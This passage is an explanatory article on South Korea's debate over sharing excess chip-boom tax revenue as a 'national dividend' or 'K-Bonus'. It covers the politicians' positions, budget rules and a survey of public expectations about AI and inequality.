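Kim's essay appeared three weeks before local elections. Asia Business Daily reports that People Power Party leader Jang Dong-hyuk said at a campaign launch in North Gyeongsang, a conservative stronghold, that taking and redistributing what companies earn was "something only a communist party would do". His party called the proposal anti-market and accused Kim of clawing back company profits.

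This attack did not apply to Kim's proposal, since the state was going to collect the tax anyway. The party's better argument was that a senior presidential aide should not use terms like "excess profits" and "national dividend" at a sensitive time for the market, because investors could mistake even his personal views for government policy. Some people in the ruling party were uneasy for the same reason. One official said that such posts help bring long-term ideas to public attention, but warned that a single word could be read as a policy signal.

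Ahn Do-geol, a Democratic Party lawmaker and former vice finance minister, defended Kim on Facebook. He said Kim wanted the state to agree on principles for using a large amount of extra corporate tax revenue before spending it, and that nobody was going to force companies to share their profits. He called the talk of socialism red-baiting that turned a discussion of long-term strategy into a political fight. Ahn was defending the need to plan ahead, and someone could agree with him on that but still prefer to use the money to repay debt.

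### Kim Yong-beom's later speeches and his resignation

Kim kept arguing for a public debate about the money. iNews24 reports that on 24 June, at a forum of the Kwanhun Club, an association of senior journalists in Seoul, he warned of "K-shaped growth", in which the country gets richer but some of its people don't share in the growth. He said economic indicators were improving but people were no less anxious about the future. He called for new social and labour policies, and for a discussion of how to balance investment, saving and welfare when using excess tax revenue.

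In his May essay, Kim wanted part of the gains to go back to all citizens, though he listed other uses too. He was more cautious in June, when he presented welfare as one of three uses that the country had to weigh against each other. In July the government chose the Future Response Fund, and Kim spent part of that month defending access to AI as a basic right.

Kim offered his resignation on 31 August, after about 15 months in the post, and Lee accepted it the next day. The presidential office gave no reason in the morning, according to iNews24, but by the afternoon it described his departure as a personnel change meant to give new momentum to carrying out policy. Pressian, a Korean news site, reports that the office distanced itself from the idea that it was holding Kim responsible for policy failures, and that people questioned the timing.

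Opposition politicians had demanded Kim's resignation mainly over housing policy and the introduction of single-stock leveraged exchange-traded funds. These funds typically aim to move twice as much each day as one company's share price, so a 10% fall in Samsung's shares would cost an investor about 20%. Yi (2026), in *Presidential chief of staff for policy resigns amid criticism on economic policies*, also connected Kim's exit with criticism of the government's economic record. A month later, when Lee appointed his economic growth secretary, Ha Joon-kyung, to replace Kim, Yi (2026), in *President appoints economic growth secretary as new policy chief*, again mentioned the leveraged funds.

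There is no good evidence that Kim left because of the national dividend. He stayed almost 16 weeks after the essay, and these accounts of his departure cite other disputes. The row in May might have left him with fewer allies when those disputes arose, but that is speculation.

### Kim Min-seok's K-Bonus

Kim Min-seok, who was Lee's first prime minister and now leads the Democratic Party, revived the idea on 30 November. He wrote on social media that, with real incomes falling and domestic demand weak, it was time to consider using excess tax revenue "in a form such as a national dividend or K-Bonus". He cited the Bank of Korea's estimate of how little of the chip boom's extra value would reach households, and said the challenge was to make the wealth circulate.

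He had been moving towards this for months. Financial News reports that he suggested considering a basic income at a World Economic Forum meeting in China in June, and mentioned it again in a speech to the National Assembly in September. In November he tied the payment to weak household finances, but he didn't say who would receive it, how much it would be or when it would come.

The figures for households are poor for a country with record exports. Kim's report in The Korea Times gives the main ones:

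| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Household income, third quarter | Up 0.8% from a year earlier |
| The same after inflation | Down 2.1% |
| Retail sales, October | Down 4.2% from September, the steepest fall since July 2020 |
| Employment, October | Up 139,000 from a year earlier, against an average rise of 193,000 in 2025 |
| Employment of young people | Down for 49 months in a row |

The fall in real income supports Kim Min-seok's case for helping households. It doesn't show that everybody should get help, because the average combines chip engineers with huge bonuses and shop assistants on shorter hours. Youth employment also began falling long before the AI boom, partly because the number of young Koreans is shrinking, which a dividend wouldn't change.

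### "Jobs, not a dividend"

Jang replied on Facebook the same day. He wrote that Kim Min-seok seemed to want to scatter money because the ruling party's ratings had collapsed, and that people needed jobs, not a dividend. Insight, a Korean news site, summarised this as a charge of populism, though the word doesn't appear in the passages it quotes from Jang.

Jang's point about jobs is reasonable, and the employment figures support it as much as they support Kim Min-seok's. A single payment might bring shops more customers for a few months, but it would not give a 25-year-old a career. However, Jang did not explain in those passages how he would create the jobs, and more tax revenue doesn't create them by itself. A government could also fund both training and a small dividend, as long as it admitted that money spent on one was not available for the other.

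Park Choong-kwon, a spokesperson for Jang's party, called the K-Bonus "a bill sent to future generations" and noted that the central bank had just raised its interest rate to 3.25%, its third increase in the second half of the year. He said the ruling party wanted to inject money into the economy while the bank was trying to tighten monetary policy. This objection would apply to any large increase in government spending while prices are rising, including some projects in the Future Response Fund.

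His party also accused the Democrats of buying votes for the next general election, due in April 2028. A payment in early 2027 would come more than a year before the vote, which makes the accusation less plausible unless the Democrats planned to repeat the payment.

Two newspapers criticised Kim Min-seok in editorials on 2 December. The conservative daily Segye Ilbo called his idea a worrying sign of "chronic fiscal addiction" and recalled the trouble Kim Yong-beom had caused with the same idea about six months earlier. The business daily Edaily asked in its headline whether this was the time to be so intoxicated, and described his proposal as giving excess tax revenue directly to citizens in cash.

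Kim Min-seok had said the day before that he hadn't settled on any single method. Speaking on his party's YouTube channel on 1 December, he denied that he was planning an election handout or taking companies' profits. He said he had used the word "dividend", in addition to the usual language of support for living costs, because the state and citizens had both contributed to the chip industry's success. The news agency Yonhap interpreted his remarks as trying to calm the criticism while leaving room for later talks with the opposition.

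On 30 November he had mainly argued that households were short of money and the government had some. In this reply the next day, he added that citizens had earned a share, as Kim Yong-beom had argued in May. A payment to relieve hardship should go mostly to people with low incomes and stop when times improve, but citizens would still be owed a share they had earned after retail sales recovered.

### What the government has said

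Lee told The Economist in June that a basic income could be a useful option, but his government planned mostly public projects to tackle much the same inequality that Kim Yong-beom wanted to address. On 7 July the presidential office said the new fund would help raise growth, narrow the gap between rich and poor, and support young people and the regions, Seoul Shinmun reports.

According to iNews24, an official in the office told reporters on 26 August that it was irresponsible for a government to spend heavily when tax revenue is high and stop when it isn't. The official said using the money to reduce debt was "not entirely wrong", but the government could not count on another year of such high revenue and might then have to issue more than 100 trillion won of bonds. The official expected the fund to support projects over three or four years rather than become permanent.

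This reasoning also counts against a permanent dividend, but less strongly against a single payment. It does not rule out repaying debt, because a government that repays bonds now will owe less when it next has to borrow.

In October Korean media reported that the finance ministry wanted to cut bond issuance by around 10 trillion won to steady the bond market, while the budget ministry was more cautious because it needed money for the fund. Neither ministry was asking for a dividend. 뉴스토마토 reports that the presidential office said officials had started with different positions but settled their differences through discussion.

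The presidential office and the finance ministry have said less about the K-Bonus. Kim's report of 6 December quotes politicians from both main parties and a fiscal researcher, but nobody from the office or the ministry. The two institutions made their earlier statements before Kim Min-seok's proposal, so we can't treat those statements as a rejection of it.

Their answer will matter because only the government can submit a budget in South Korea. Under the constitution, the National Assembly can't increase spending or add a new item without the government's consent. The Democrats and their allies had 158 votes for the act creating the Future Response Fund, which suggests that they could pass a supplementary budget over the opposition's objections if the government proposed one.

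Kim Min-seok made his K-Bonus suggestion two days before the constitutional deadline for the 2027 budget, and some politicians worried that he had made the final negotiations harder. Segye Ilbo reported that adding a new cash programme that late was close to impossible, but that the government could in theory draw on the fund's reserve for a supplementary budget early in 2027.

On 3 December the party's policy chief, Kwon Chil-seung, pointed to another source of money. He said the government had discretion over about 20% of the fund. The fund will spend 38.97 trillion won in 2027, so 20% would be 7.8 trillion won, or about 150,000 won per person. But Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute told The Korea Times that the rule lets officials move money between existing programmes but not start a new one. He said they could transfer the reserve to the main budget but would still need the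 Assembly's approval to spend it on a dividend.

### How the two proposals differ

The two Kims used the same name for proposals with different purposes:

| | Kim Yong-beom, May | Kim Min-seok, November |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Excess tax revenue he expected from the boom | Excess tax revenue the state was already collecting |
| Main reason | The whole population built the industrial base | Real incomes were falling and demand was weak |
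| Form of payment | Open, with pensions, grants and education accounts among the examples | Open, with no recipients or amount given |
| Timing | Principles first, then a lasting arrangement | When households are struggling, possibly in 2027 |
| Speaker's authority | Presidential aide whose office called the essay personal | Leader of the ruling party, who cannot submit a budget |

Kim Yong-beom wanted a lasting way to share the gains from a long boom, while Kim Min-seok, at least in his first post, wanted to help households through a weak period. Paying out only when the economy is weak is a practical problem, because tax revenue usually falls at those times. In a year like 2023, there would have been no excess revenue to share even if every household had needed help. Kim Min-seok could propose the K-Bonus in 2026 only because chip exports were booming while shops were losing sales. Those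 two conditions would rarely occur together, so households couldn't depend on a payment that required both.

Kim Min-seok had more political power than Kim Yong-beom. As a party leader, he could bargain over legislation and organise votes in the Assembly, whereas Kim Yong-beom, as an aide, could only advise the president. But Kim Yong-beom worked much closer to the people who write the budget.

### What do South Koreans think?

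The most relevant recent survey covered AI and the economy. The Korea Information Society Development Institute, a government research body, ran it with the science ministry and nine academic associations and published the results on 3 December. According to IANS's *AI transition to benefit S. Korean economy* (2026), they polled 2,067 South Koreans aged 15 to 69 "over the past year", so some people may have answered before Kim Yong-beom posted his essay.

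| What people expected from a shift to AI | Share |
|---|---|
| The South Korean economy would grow, looking ten years ahead | 65.7% |
| Their own and their families' quality of life could improve | 41.1% |
| Their household finances could improve | 24.5% |
| Gaps in wealth and pay could widen | 71.1% |

IANS paraphrases the questions instead of quoting them. The exact wording matters because people may agree more readily that AI "could" widen gaps than that it "will". If the sample was random, the margin of error was about two percentage points, too small to change the overall results.

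Many South Koreans expect the country to gain more from AI than they will themselves. At least 41.2% of survey respondents expected economic growth but did not expect their own household finances to improve. The shares expecting growth and wider gaps add up to 136.8%, so at least 36.8% expected both. A dividend would probably appeal to these people, but the survey did not ask whether they wanted one.

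People who worry about inequality may want a dividend or higher property taxes, or may agree with Jang that jobs matter more. Some may expect wider gaps but not mind them, or may mind them but distrust the government to spend the money well. A researcher at the institute responded to the results by calling for measures to make AI benefit wages and the employment safety net, which could mean training or unemployment insurance rather than a payment to everyone.

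A simple calculation shows how little the 71.1% reveals about support. If w is the share of people who expect wider gaps, a is support for a dividend among them, and b is support among everyone else, then

total support = w × a + (1 − w) × b

The survey found that about 70% of respondents expect wider gaps, but it does not show how many people in either group support a dividend, so overall support could be well below or well above half. If 40% of those who expect wider gaps and 20% of the others support a dividend, total support is 34%. If those shares are 70% and 30%, total support is 58%.

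A useful poll would have to name the amount, the alternatives and the source of the money, since people may answer differently if they think the state is taking company profits. Pollsters could ask half of their sample whether the government should pay everyone 150,000 won from excess tax revenue, and ask the other half to choose between that payment and spending the same 7.8 trillion won on debt repayment or job training. If support were much lower in the second group than in the first, it would probably mean that many people like the payment but prefer another use for the money.
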